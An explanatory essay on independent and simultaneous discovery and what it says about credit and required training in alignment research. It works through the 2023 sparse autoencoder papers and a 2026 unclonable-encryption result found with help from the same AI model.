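# Independent and simultaneous discovery of alignment methods, and what it shows about credit and necessary training

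## What multiple discovery is, and why it bears on who is needed in alignment

In autumn 2023, two research teams published nearly the same method for looking inside language models, the AI systems that produce text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in September, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, appeared on 4 October. Both teams used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers by combining a few components at a time from a large set.

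If researchers with different training reach the same method at about the same time, the field may not have needed any one kind of training to find it. The timing alone doesn't establish this, because researchers at different institutions can have much more in common than their affiliations suggest.

### Multiples and singletons

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the main terms for this subject. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) uses "multiples" as shorthand for similar discoveries that scientists make independently of one another. These discoveries can be years apart, as when a scientist unknowingly repeats a stranger's earlier finding. Merton's 1961 paper on the same subject, quoted at length in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, defines the opposite term, singletons, as "discoveries made only once in the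 history of science". Slightly tighter definitions make particular cases easier to judge. A multiple discovery is the same result or method reached by two or more groups, none of which took it from another. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group made.

Calculus is the familiar example of a multiple. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked it out in the seventeenth century, and their supporters then fought for decades over whether Leibniz had copied Newton. In 1712 the Royal Society appointed a committee to examine the documents, and Newton wrote its report, which found in his favor. Historians now accept that the two men discovered calculus independently, but they had shared sources. Both built on analytic geometry, the technique of describing curves with equations, which René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat had developed earlier in the century.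 Newton and Leibniz had also exchanged letters about their work in the 1670s.

The traditional rival to this picture is the heroic theory of invention, which holds that discoveries come from exceptional individuals and would not happen without them. Multiples are hard for this theory to explain. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton went further and concluded that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the ones that need special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes Merton's view as being that singletons are "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that someone else would have made the discovery if it had not already been published. Merton's evidence included scientists' anxiety about priority. That anxiety is real and shows that scientists fear rivals, but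 it doesn't show that the rivals were close to making the same discoveries.

True singletons are also very hard to recognize. Claude Shannon's information theory is a popular candidate. The discussion thread *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* lists it because the nearest earlier work was about twenty years old and nobody had got significantly closer since. One commenter there replies that Shannon's field may have been ripe, with competitors close behind him who never got the chance to publish. The same commenter suggests that a singleton is easy to verify only when it has been neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were, but notes that several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later anyway.

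Merton thought that both individuals and circumstances explain discoveries. In his account, other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them to do it. So a person can save everyone a great deal of time without being indispensable in the long run. Most of the interesting disagreements about alignment research are about how much time individual researchers save.

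### What an alignment method works on

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people responsible for them intend. An alignment method is any technique that helps, whether by showing what a model is computing or by changing what it does.

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation arranged in layers. The text goes in as numbers, and each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The whole list is an activation vector, and each position in it belongs to one neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, and can silence or stimulate neurons to see what changes. But reading the neurons one by one mostly fails. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied,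 a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Two numbers are enough to see how that can happen. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and produces the activation vector (2, 1). A pair of numbers is also an arrow on a flat sheet of paper, so it points in a direction. Suppose further that the model marks legal text with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Korean text with the direction (0.8, −0.6). Then:

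(2, 1) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6)

The right-hand side is a linear combination, which is a sum of scaled vectors. Read this way, the input is strongly legal and somewhat Korean. The first neuron has a value of 2, of which 1.2 comes from the legal vector and 0.8 from the Korean one, but nobody could work out that split from the 2 alone.

The real problem is harder, because a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons, a hypothesis that researchers call superposition. Add a third direction to the example, roughly (0.89, 0.45), for poetry. Now (2, 1) could equally well be 2.24 units of poetry with no law or Korean in it at all. A sparse autoencoder leans towards explanations that use few directions, and it has to learn the directions too, from millions or billions of recorded activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues write the general case as

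$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector (512 numbers long in their model), each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is the strength with which that direction is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The approach has lasted: *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes training the autoencoder on activation vectors from one fixed layer, with the language model itself frozen.

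Other methods change the activations instead of reading them. Adding three units of the Korean direction to (2, 1) gives (4.4, −0.8), and if the direction is right, the model's output should shift towards Korean. The added vector is called a steering vector.

This mathematics is not specific to one discipline. Physicists, statisticians, engineers and computer scientists all learn about linear combinations early in their degrees. If particular training was necessary, it must have been for something else, such as suspecting that a network's concepts would be sparse directions, or knowing which old technique would find them.

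### Training, reading and shared sources

A researcher's training is the discipline in which they studied or worked before they took up the problem, as distinct from what they read afterwards. Leibniz, for example, held a doctorate in law and learned most of his mathematics later. Anthropic's summary page for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) places the work in a line of earlier efforts to interpret complicated systems in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. That is good evidence of what the team had read, but it doesn't show whether anyone on the team had trained as a neuroscientist, because a computer scientist can read neuroscience papers without that training.

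A discovery can depend on a discipline's published work without requiring anyone trained in that discipline. Perhaps nobody would have built sparse autoencoders for language models if neuroscientists had never studied sparse codes. Even so, a laboratory in 2023 would not necessarily have needed to employ a neuroscientist, because anyone could already read the papers.

A group's route to a method is the chain of earlier results, tools and people that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues described much of their route in print. They took the mathematical problem from work on sparse dictionary learning that goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field in 1997, the idea of superposition from a 2022 paper, and their immediate starting point from a report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder, existed before it was used on language models. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng were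 training sparse autoencoders directly on images by 2011, according to the short history in *Position* (2025), a paper on what the method is good for.

Two groups have a shared source when both reached a method through the same earlier paper, talk, person or tool. Robert Huben, one of the September authors, acknowledged one straight away in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*: both teams had followed the lead of the Sharkey report, though Huben did not know how directly it had influenced Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues name another, Anthropic's own previous paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a single sentence, they say the earlier reports "independently investigated" the approach and did so in response to that paper. Both descriptions can be true, because groups can work separately on ideas from the same source.

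### Who was first, who was needed, and which discipline was needed

Arguments about simultaneous discovery tend to slide between three questions that have different answers.

Who was first depends on dates. Cunningham and colleagues published weeks before Anthropic, and Sharkey and co-authors published before both if an interim report counts. But we can't tell from the order of publication what would have happened if the first group had not done the work.

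Whether someone was needed for a discovery depends on what would have happened without them. In *Leading the Parade*, alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the person at the front of a marching band, who seems to be in charge. If that person wandered off down a side street, Wentworth supposes, the band would carry on along its route. Wentworth counts Newton as a parade leader, since Leibniz also discovered calculus, and adds that need comes in degrees, asking "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?"

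Wentworth also makes the stronger claim that someone else would probably have discovered calculus soon without Newton and Leibniz, because it would be surprising if two people found it and nobody else was close. A commenter on the essay disagrees, guessing that perhaps five people alive at the time could have done it and asking why, if the idea was so ripe, only two found it rather than tens or hundreds. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace jointly announced natural selection about a year and a half before *On the Origin of Species* appeared, and by the commenter's account nobody else published anything on it in the interval, even though the idea was public.

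The commenter has the stronger argument. Leibniz's work is excellent evidence that calculus would have been discovered without Newton, but much weaker evidence that it would have been discovered without either of them. Merton, who was as keen on multiples as anyone, conceded a related point. Historical records usually include the people who solved a problem and omit those who tried and failed, so nobody really knows how many competent people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton called the conditions under which discoveries become inevitable "still poorly identified".

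Which discipline was needed is a separate question from which people were needed. Suppose both 2023 teams had relied on a physicist for the central idea. The method would probably have been found without either one of the teams, but every path to it would still have required physics. A researcher can also be nearly irreplaceable because of stubbornness or good taste in problems, with the degree playing no part. A discipline is necessary if nobody would have found the method by a stated date without it. The definition needs a date because almost no training is necessary over fifty years, while a lot of it may be over six months. The number of discoverers matters less here than how they differ, since one team that succeeded without a physicist is better evidence about whether physics was necessary than ten teams that each had one.

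### What hangs on the answer

This evidence is most immediately useful for hiring. In April 2024, Anthropic (2024) estimated that perhaps 50 full-time positions existed in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their outputs. Its own team held 17 of them and had hired ten people in 2023. In a field that small, one employer's opinion about which degrees count strongly affects who works on the subject. Employers whose criteria are too narrow shut out people who would have made discoveries, but if nobody recruits from a discipline that is necessary, the methods that depend on it are found later.

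Merton thought it a fallacy for funders to conclude from a multiple discovery that one of the grants was wasted. With fewer teams working on a hard problem, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for a while. Agreement between the discoverers also helps confirm the result and makes other scientists more likely to notice it. Huben described the two teams' overlap as a form of replication.

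People draw conclusions about AI policy from these cases as well. Under Huben's post, one commenter took the 2023 episode to show that "no one team is critical", so that slowing research down would mean stopping every team. That could be true, but the episode is poor support for it. Both teams were following up an earlier Anthropic paper, and without that paper both might have been late. (They might not: Cunningham and colleagues cite a group that had applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model in 2021.)

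Scientific reputation mostly goes to whoever was first. Wentworth would rather it followed counterfactual credit, meaning credit in proportion to what would have been lost or delayed without the contributor. But someone can choose a hard, neglected problem for good reasons, solve it, and then learn that a stranger had made the same choice. A reader of Wentworth's essay fairly objects that giving this person less credit seems to punish them for something they could not have known. The objection is strongest when credit is meant to reward good judgement, and much weaker when a funder only wants to know what would be missing without a given group.

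All of these uses depend on judging the case in the right order. The first step is to establish whether the results were the same, close in time and independent, and how far back the routes to them join. The second is to correct for how the case came to anyone's attention, because a near-tie between rivals makes a better story than a discovery with no rival and gives historians more to argue about. The third is to ask whether a person or a discipline was necessary, and by what date. Credit comes last, because dividing it requires an estimate of how long the discovery would have been delayed without each contributor, and any earlier mistake about who knew what would distort that estimate.

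## How to test whether two discoveries were the same, simultaneous and independent

Testing a supposed multiple discovery takes four steps: comparing what the groups found, dating the work, tracing where each group's ideas came from, and recording what each person had trained in. The comparison comes first because there is no need to trace the sources of two results that turn out to be different. Every step can mislead, and a case from July 2026 shows how.

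*Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) and *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) prove the same result in quantum cryptography. Both were submitted to the preprint server arXiv on Thursday, 23 July, a little over three hours apart. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai are professors at different University of California campuses, and Seyoon Ragavan is a doctoral student at MIT. All three credited the central idea to the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* gives the fullest account of how this happened.

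The result concerns unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. A sender encrypts one bit in a set of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. An adversary intercepts the qubits and divides them in any way between two accomplices who can't communicate. Both accomplices then learn the key, and they win if both name the right bit. They can always win half the time by agreeing beforehand on the same random guess, so a scheme is good if they can't do noticeably better. In Ragavan's account, every earlier solution was inefficient, left the adversary too large an advantage, or needed extra assumptions.

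### Comparing the results

The more detail we use to describe two discoveries, the less likely they are to count as the same. The historian Thomas Kuhn raised this problem in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which a dozen people supposedly discovered between the 1820s and the 1850s. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Kuhn's denial that they all found the same thing. Kuhn instead saw a "rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" that soon afterwards went into the theory.

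The details support Kuhn. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, describe how the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained steam engines in 1824. Carnot thought heat was a fluid that did work by moving from a hot body to a cold one, as water does when it falls past a mill wheel, and that the engine used none of it up. In the 1840s James Joule, a brewer's son from Manchester, measured how much water warmed when falling weights stirred it, and concluded that heat and motion turn into each other. Both men found that heat and work are related, but Carnot's book contradicts Joule's conclusion that heat turns into work, so whether they made the same discovery depends on how it is described. Carnot later changed his mind in notes he never published.

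For mathematics, Whitty suggests counting single theorems rather than whole theories. The origins of a theory such as calculus may be muddled, but a theorem has an exact statement, so we can check whether two people both proved it.

Alignment methods are rarely clearly defined, so a method has to be described before its discoveries are counted. In *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, Duerr and Mills (2023) discuss a useful tool for this, which the philosopher Robert Hudson calls a base description. It gives just enough detail to recognise the thing discovered. For a method, it should cover the aim, the inputs, the algorithm and the result. Anyone who writes the description afterwards can loosen it until a favourite pair matches, or tighten it until it excludes an unwelcome rival. It also helps to report how the count would change under a slightly looser or tighter description.

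Two discoveries can be the same even if they have different names. In 1922 the statistician Udny Yule modelled how biological genera gain species, and decades later the economist Herbert Simon modelled how often words recur in a book. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tested whether these were the same model by deriving one from the other. In a slightly modified version of Yule's model, each existing species gives rise to new species at rate *s* and to new genera at rate *g*, so a fraction α = *g*/(*s* + *g*) of all events starts a new genus. If this fraction replaces Simon's probability that the next word is a new one, both models predict that larger genera (or more common words) are rarer according to the same power law, with exponent 2 + *g*/*s*. Yule's original model gives 1 + *g*/*s* instead, and only the original fits the data on real genera, where the exponent was about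 1.5. Whether Yule and Simon found the same model therefore depends on which version of Yule's model one compares with Simon's.

The July case needs the same treatment. In both papers the key is a Pauli string, a list that assigns one of the letters I, X, Y or Z to each of the *n* qubits. Every string except the one of all I's specifies a measurement with two possible outcomes, +1 and −1. To send a 0, the sender prepares a random state that is certain to give +1, and to send a 1, a random state that is certain to give −1. Anyone who knows the string can make the measurement and read the bit.

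Ragavan draws the key from all 4ⁿ − 1 usable strings. Ananth and Sahai require the first letter to be X or Y, which leaves 2²ⁿ⁻¹ strings. A very fine description would make these different schemes, and the two security guarantees do look different on the page. But both are cases of one formula:

$$\Pr[\text{both accomplices are right}] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2^n}{K}}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible keys. With 20 qubits, this limits the accomplices' success to about 50.07% in Ananth and Sahai's scheme and 50.05% in Ragavan's.

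The proofs also match closely, except in their last steps. In both, the difficulty is that each accomplice can do well alone by being right on different occasions from the other. For example, if an adversary tosses a coin to decide which accomplice gets the whole ciphertext, each is right three-quarters of the time, but both are right only half the time. Both proofs handle this with an operator $D$ that measures how often the accomplices disagree. Ragavan uses $(D + \delta I)^{-1}$, which gives more weight to the cases where they agree. In the same notation, Ananth and Sahai use $t(D + tI)^{-1}$, which is the same apart from a scale factor.

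Comparison with earlier work is harder, because researchers can describe the same facts differently. In early July, Pierre Botteron, Anne Broadbent and four others had published a scheme that also hides a bit in the outcome of a secret Pauli measurement, though it uses only a small set of mutually "anticommuting" strings. Ananth and Sahai call their construction "not new" and credit it to that group. Ragavan, whose scheme is almost identical to Ananth and Sahai's, describes the earlier one only as similar and adds that his techniques don't seem to give useful bounds for it.

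In a third paper from the same month, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026) studied a family of schemes that includes Ragavan's exact scheme, but they proved only partial security for it. One of their bounds is the formula above with its second term multiplied by *d*, the maximum size of each accomplice's quantum system. The bound becomes useless as *d* grows, so it doesn't prove security against an adversary with unlimited resources. There were therefore two discoveries in July if the base description is "an efficient scheme for one bit, with no extra assumptions and an exponentially small advantage for any adversary", but three if it is "use general Pauli strings as keys".

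### Dating the work

The dates that matter for each group are when it started and when it had the result, not when the result was published. Takakazu Seki's account of what we now call the Bernoulli numbers appeared in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's appeared in Switzerland in 1713. Both men had been dead for years, so the one-year gap reflects when their editors published the work and can't be used to date the discoveries.

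Better evidence comes from the earliest dated trace of the work, such as an email, a draft, a talk or a change to the code, along with the upload time of each preprint version. As Duerr and Mills explain, Kuhn thought any single date for the discovery of a new kind of phenomenon was arbitrary, because discoverers must recognise both that something exists and what it is, which can take a long time. For a method, the practical answer is to record the interval from the first written sketch to the first version that worked.

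Preprint dates also need careful reading. Ananth and Sahai submitted at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time and Ragavan at 1:53 p.m. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, papers that arrive before 2 p.m. Eastern (11 a.m. Pacific) on a Thursday normally go public that evening, while later ones wait until Sunday. The deadline fell between the two submissions, so on the normal schedule, papers submitted three hours and eighteen minutes apart would have gone public three days apart. The date printed on Ragavan's paper is 27 July, four days after he submitted it, probably because a typesetting command inserted the current date. According to another arXiv help page, *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?*, this command prints the day on which the server processed the file.

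The start dates are more informative. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the problem at a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier in July, and OpenAI had only just released the model. Ragavan, who had tried the problem without success a couple of years before, told Scientific American that the new idea was two weeks and a day old. It isn't surprising that two groups finish within days of each other when they start from the same event with the same new tool. The three-hour gap is mostly luck, and the near-tie is poor evidence that the solution was about to appear anyway. Botteron and colleagues date their idea to May, before the talk, which is better evidence that the scheme was within reach, though it rests on their own word.

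### Tracing the sources

The test can start with the reference list in each paper's first version, because authors add their rivals' papers to later versions once they learn of them. Ragavan's first version doesn't mention Ananth and Sahai's paper. The three researchers have since merged their work, and the merged version of Ananth and Sahai's paper cites both originals, so its reference list doesn't help establish who knew what in July. A missing citation is weak evidence of independence by itself, though, because a researcher who had borrowed an idea might also omit the citation.

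Acknowledgements can reveal contact that citations don't. Ragavan thanks Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students, for helpful discussions, which makes Lin a possible link between the two teams. According to Scientific American, Ragavan emailed Lin the proof on the day of the submissions. Lin couldn't look at it yet because he was in a meeting with Ananth, where he heard about the other proof. So each proof existed before Lin could have passed on anything about the other. An email containing a complete proof is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* also reports that neither team knew of the other, but it links to the magazine article and gives much the same account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

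Shared advisers, reading groups and talks matter because they pass on problems and hunches that may never reach a reference list. Researchers' statements can fill some of the gaps, but nobody can judge their own originality neutrally, and people forget where they came across an idea. Ananth, for example, remembered only just before posting that he had seen the model's proposed scheme somewhere.

Two discoveries can be independent even if both groups shared some background, as all mathematicians share arithmetic. A shared source counts against independence only if it gave both groups the problem in the form they solved, or an ingredient that wasn't already routine in their field.

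Groups made a discovery independently if they shared no such source and had no contact. Bernoulli and Seki are a strong example. Whitty cites historians who looked into possible links between Europe and Japan and judged the two discoveries independent.

In parallel work from a shared source, both groups drew on the same specific source, but neither knew of the other's progress until it had its own result. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman each proved a 1926 conjecture about matrices, and both used the same inequality from 1930s geometry. The 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders may also belong in this grade.

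Work is informed by contact when at least one group learned something about the other's work before finishing its own, even if only that the problem was solvable. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, who proved the same theorem in algebra, were at the same institution and in close touch. Such cases can still be multiples, because a group that receives a hint still has to work out the proof itself. But if the method itself passed from one group to the other, there was only one discovery.

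Further historical research can lower a grade. *Kuhn Revisited*, a talk given at a conference in July 2026, expanded Kuhn's list of energy pioneers from twelve to twenty and concluded that virtually all of them either had contact with others in the group or knew their relevant work. If this holds up, one of the most famous multiples in science belongs largely in the grade for contact.

### When both groups use the same AI model

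Either the Simons talk or the AI model is enough on its own to make the July case parallel work from a shared source.

A shared tool counts as a shared source only if it supplies an idea, and here the model supplied the main one. Ananth and Sahai state that the model generated the construction and the main ideas of the proof. Ragavan reports that the model's agents settled on the Pauli scheme and found a complete proof in the sixth round of work. If two people put a question to the same well-read colleague and got the same answer, nobody would say that they had each discovered it separately, even though the colleague's answers, like the model's, can vary from one occasion to the next.

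The two teams used the model very differently. Ragavan ran it for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system from UCLA that helps models propose solutions and criticise them. Both teams still reached nearly the same scheme and the same way of handling disagreement between the accomplices.

Two discoveries may match because a model's training makes it tend to try the same steps whoever is asking, or because the problem has one natural solution that any strong solver would find. Ivezic (2026), in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*, worries about the first explanation but concedes that the second would look exactly the same. Broadbent, who helped devise the earlier scheme, told Scientific American that in hindsight this was "an obvious thing to look into".

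The third group's experience supports the natural-solution explanation for the scheme, but leaves open whether it also explains the proof, which the group didn't find in full. Botteron and colleagues report that they came up with the idea of using general Pauli strings themselves, and that they consulted GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. So the scheme didn't depend on GPT-5.6, although one of the three had worked on the earlier scheme and had a head start. A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving the problem to several models that haven't been exposed to the July papers and comparing what they produce.

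Agreement between two people is also weaker evidence that they are right if they used the same model. Ivezic, a security consultant, recalls that when Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on an important family of codes in 2024, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick separately found the same error within eight days. Their agreement was convincing because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason, though they might if both relied on one model. In the July case, this affects how many separate discoverers to count. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because Ragavan also released a version of the security proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

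Another case from the same month looks more independent. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST is considering for protection against quantum computers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best-known attack on HAWK in 60 hours of work, effectively halving the key strength. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical path. A shared model therefore can't explain the coincidence. But the case is also a weaker multiple, because the teams had the same target but found different algorithms. Both teams also got the problem from the same source, since NIST's competition had brought HAWK to the attention of cryptographers worldwide.

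Judging such cases depends on what people disclose. In August 2026, several cryptographers checking Daniel Simon's claimed quantum algorithm circulated notes they had written with AI help. According to Ivezic, one byline jokingly listed Claude and GPT without versions, and another author disclosed only that the draft had AI assistance. If those two notes had shared an error, nobody could have told from the disclosures whether it came from one model or two. For recent work, the record should include the name and version of every model, what the researchers gave it to read, and which steps each one supplied.

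### Recording each person's training

The affiliations listed on two papers are not enough to show that the discoveries were independent, because a researcher may have changed employers recently. Whitty gives the example of Stephen Cook, who was at the University of Toronto in 1971 when he proved a founding theorem of computational complexity. Cook had earned his doctorate at Harvard and had recently been a colleague of Richard Karp at Berkeley. Whitty thinks Karp might well have found the same result.

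Affiliations are an even worse guide to discipline. Two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, found a famous theorem about graphs at about the same time as Kazimierz Kuratowski in Poland. Frink's doctorate was in algebra and Smith's was in topology. Alfredo Andreini, an entomologist, rediscovered a classification of tilings in 1907, two years after a Scottish mathematician had done so.

It is useful to record each author's degree subjects, doctoral adviser, earlier jobs and how they came to work on the problem. Earlier jobs matter because people learn skills from them too. Bowler and Morus note that Joule's background in brewing gave him the thermometers and the know-how for his delicate measurements. For a team, it also matters who contributed the central step. A neuroscientist on the author list is no evidence that the method needed neuroscience if that person mainly maintained the servers.

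In the July case, the three authors came from different universities, but all work in cryptography. In the merged paper's acknowledgments, Ragavan credits Alexander Poremba and Vinod Vaikuntanathan with introducing the problem, and Sahai credits Fatih Kaleoglu, who has written several papers on it with Ananth. The case therefore can't show whether someone without that training could have made the same discovery.

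The model complicates this step as well. According to a table in the merged version of Ananth and Sahai, the authors chose the research question without AI and used AI for the approach, the proof, the writing and the checking. A model trained on text from every discipline can supply an idea from a field none of its users has studied, so their degrees no longer show which disciplines' ideas went into the result. Their training may still have shaped how they used the model. In the early rounds, Ragavan's agents relied on an elaborate technique and got only weak bounds. He pushed them to look for a simpler argument, based on how much certain operators can stretch a vector, and they eventually found one. Someone with a different background might not have known to ask for that.

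## Sparse autoencoders for language models, 2022 to 2023

According to Huben, the two teams that published sparse autoencoder papers in autumn 2023 were pleasantly surprised to find each other working along similar lines. But both were answering a question that Anthropic had posed a year earlier, and both used a technique that a third group had already tested and published. The person who introduced the technique at Anthropic had commented on the third group's report before it came out.

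### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and Harvard, posed the question in *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022). Researchers had suspected superposition for some time, and the team showed it happening in networks small enough to understand completely.

In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five concepts, which they called features, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

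An even smaller example shows why it matters that features are rare. Suppose a network has to store two on-or-off features, A and B, in a single number. It can store A as +1 and B as −1. To read A, it replaces the stored number with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. To read B, it flips the sign and then applies ReLU. If only A is on, the stored number is 1, so A correctly reads as 1 and B as 0. If both are on, they cancel out and the network loses both. But if each is on one time in ten, independently of the other, both are on for only one input in a hundred. A network that used its number only for A would miss B one time in ten.

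A layer with *n* neurons has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A large layer in a real network can therefore hold a great many rare features with little interference.

Superposition makes it hard to read the features back out. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways forward: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. They called the second option "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" and wrote it out in a footnote. Given a table of activation vectors, the task is to find a set of directions and a mostly empty table of strengths that together reproduce it. They expected this to be a huge engineering job for a large model, with a starting table of perhaps millions of neurons by billions of words.

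### How a sparse autoencoder works

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes the two steps that classical sparse coding alternates between. The first step holds the directions fixed and finds the few that best explain each activation vector. The second holds those explanations fixed and improves the directions. The first step is slow because it requires a separate search for every vector. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single quick calculation learned during training.

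In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the calculation has two halves:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, subtracts a constant offset $\mathbf{b}_d$, multiplies the result by a table of weights $W_e$, adds a second offset $\mathbf{b}_e$ and sets any negative values to zero. This gives $\mathbf{f}$, a list of strengths with one entry per feature. There are usually many more features than neurons. The second line is the decoder, the familiar weighted sum of directions, which are stored as the columns of $W_d$. It gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the autoencoder's approximation of $\mathbf{x}$.

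Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

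We can try this on the two-neuron layer with directions for legal text (0.6, 0.8), Korean (0.8, −0.6) and poetry (0.89, 0.45). Suppose the encoder and decoder both use these directions, all the offsets are zero, λ is 0.1 and the activation vector is (2, 1). The encoder's strength for legal text is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for Korean and 2.24 for poetry. None of these is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and the decoder adds all three contributions to get (4, 2), which is twice the original vector. The reconstruction loss is 2² + 1² = 5, and the penalty adds 0.1 × 5.24, for a total of about 5.52.

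The autoencoder can do much better by changing the encoder's offsets. Offsets of −2 for legal text and −1 for Korean would turn both off and leave only poetry, which rebuilds (2, 1) exactly at a loss of 0.22. Turning off poetry instead would also rebuild it exactly, from two units of legal text and one of Korean, but at a loss of 0.30. The penalty therefore favors poetry because it uses less total strength, not because the data show that it is correct. Minimizing total strength leads to the model's own concepts only if those concepts are sparse.

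The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. A commenter on the third group's report gives the example of an autoencoder that has one feature, has to rebuild the number 2, and is trained to minimize the squared error plus the size of its guess. A guess of 2 gives a total of 2, while a guess of 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, which is the lowest possible total, so the best guess is below the correct value.

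### The report that came first

The third group responded to Elhage and colleagues within about three months. In mid-December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, writing for the AI safety company Conjecture, posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They gave Anthropic's recent results as the reason for their search.

They began with artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. They chose random directions to serve as features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and generated fake activation vectors by combining a few at a time. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors alone and checked how closely its directions matched the original ones.

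The match was very good when the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong, a range of almost a factor of ten. The autoencoder still found nearly all the right features when it had up to eight times as many as it needed. But a low reconstruction loss wasn't enough to show that it had found the right features, because when the penalty was too weak, it rebuilt the data well from the wrong directions. Sharkey and his co-authors had thought it might fail this way, and so had a couple of other researchers they knew who were working on the same problem.

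Their results on a real six-layer language model were much less convincing. Autoencoders of different sizes learned rather different features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the right settings. They published anyway so that others could start building on the work.

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs (who also publishes as Logan Smith) and Robert Huben posted partial replications in June 2023. In July, Riggs reported hundreds of features in a small language model that each seemed to have one meaning, and Cunningham used an automated test to show that such features were easier to interpret than neurons. Working with Aidan Ewart and supervised by Sharkey, they turned this work into the September paper.

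### How alike the two papers were

Huben's post, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, appeared three days after Anthropic's paper and is still the handiest guide to the differences.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | A custom model with 1 layer |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
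| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Offsets | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training samples | About 10 million | 8 billion |
| Features that stop responding | Left alone | Resampled during training |

The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. An MLP layer is one of the parts that add to it, and it contains the neurons. Cunningham's team used models from Pythia, a family that anyone can download. Excluding the parts that translate between words and numbers, the two they used were roughly 95 and 1,500 times as large as Anthropic's. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on about 800 times as much data.

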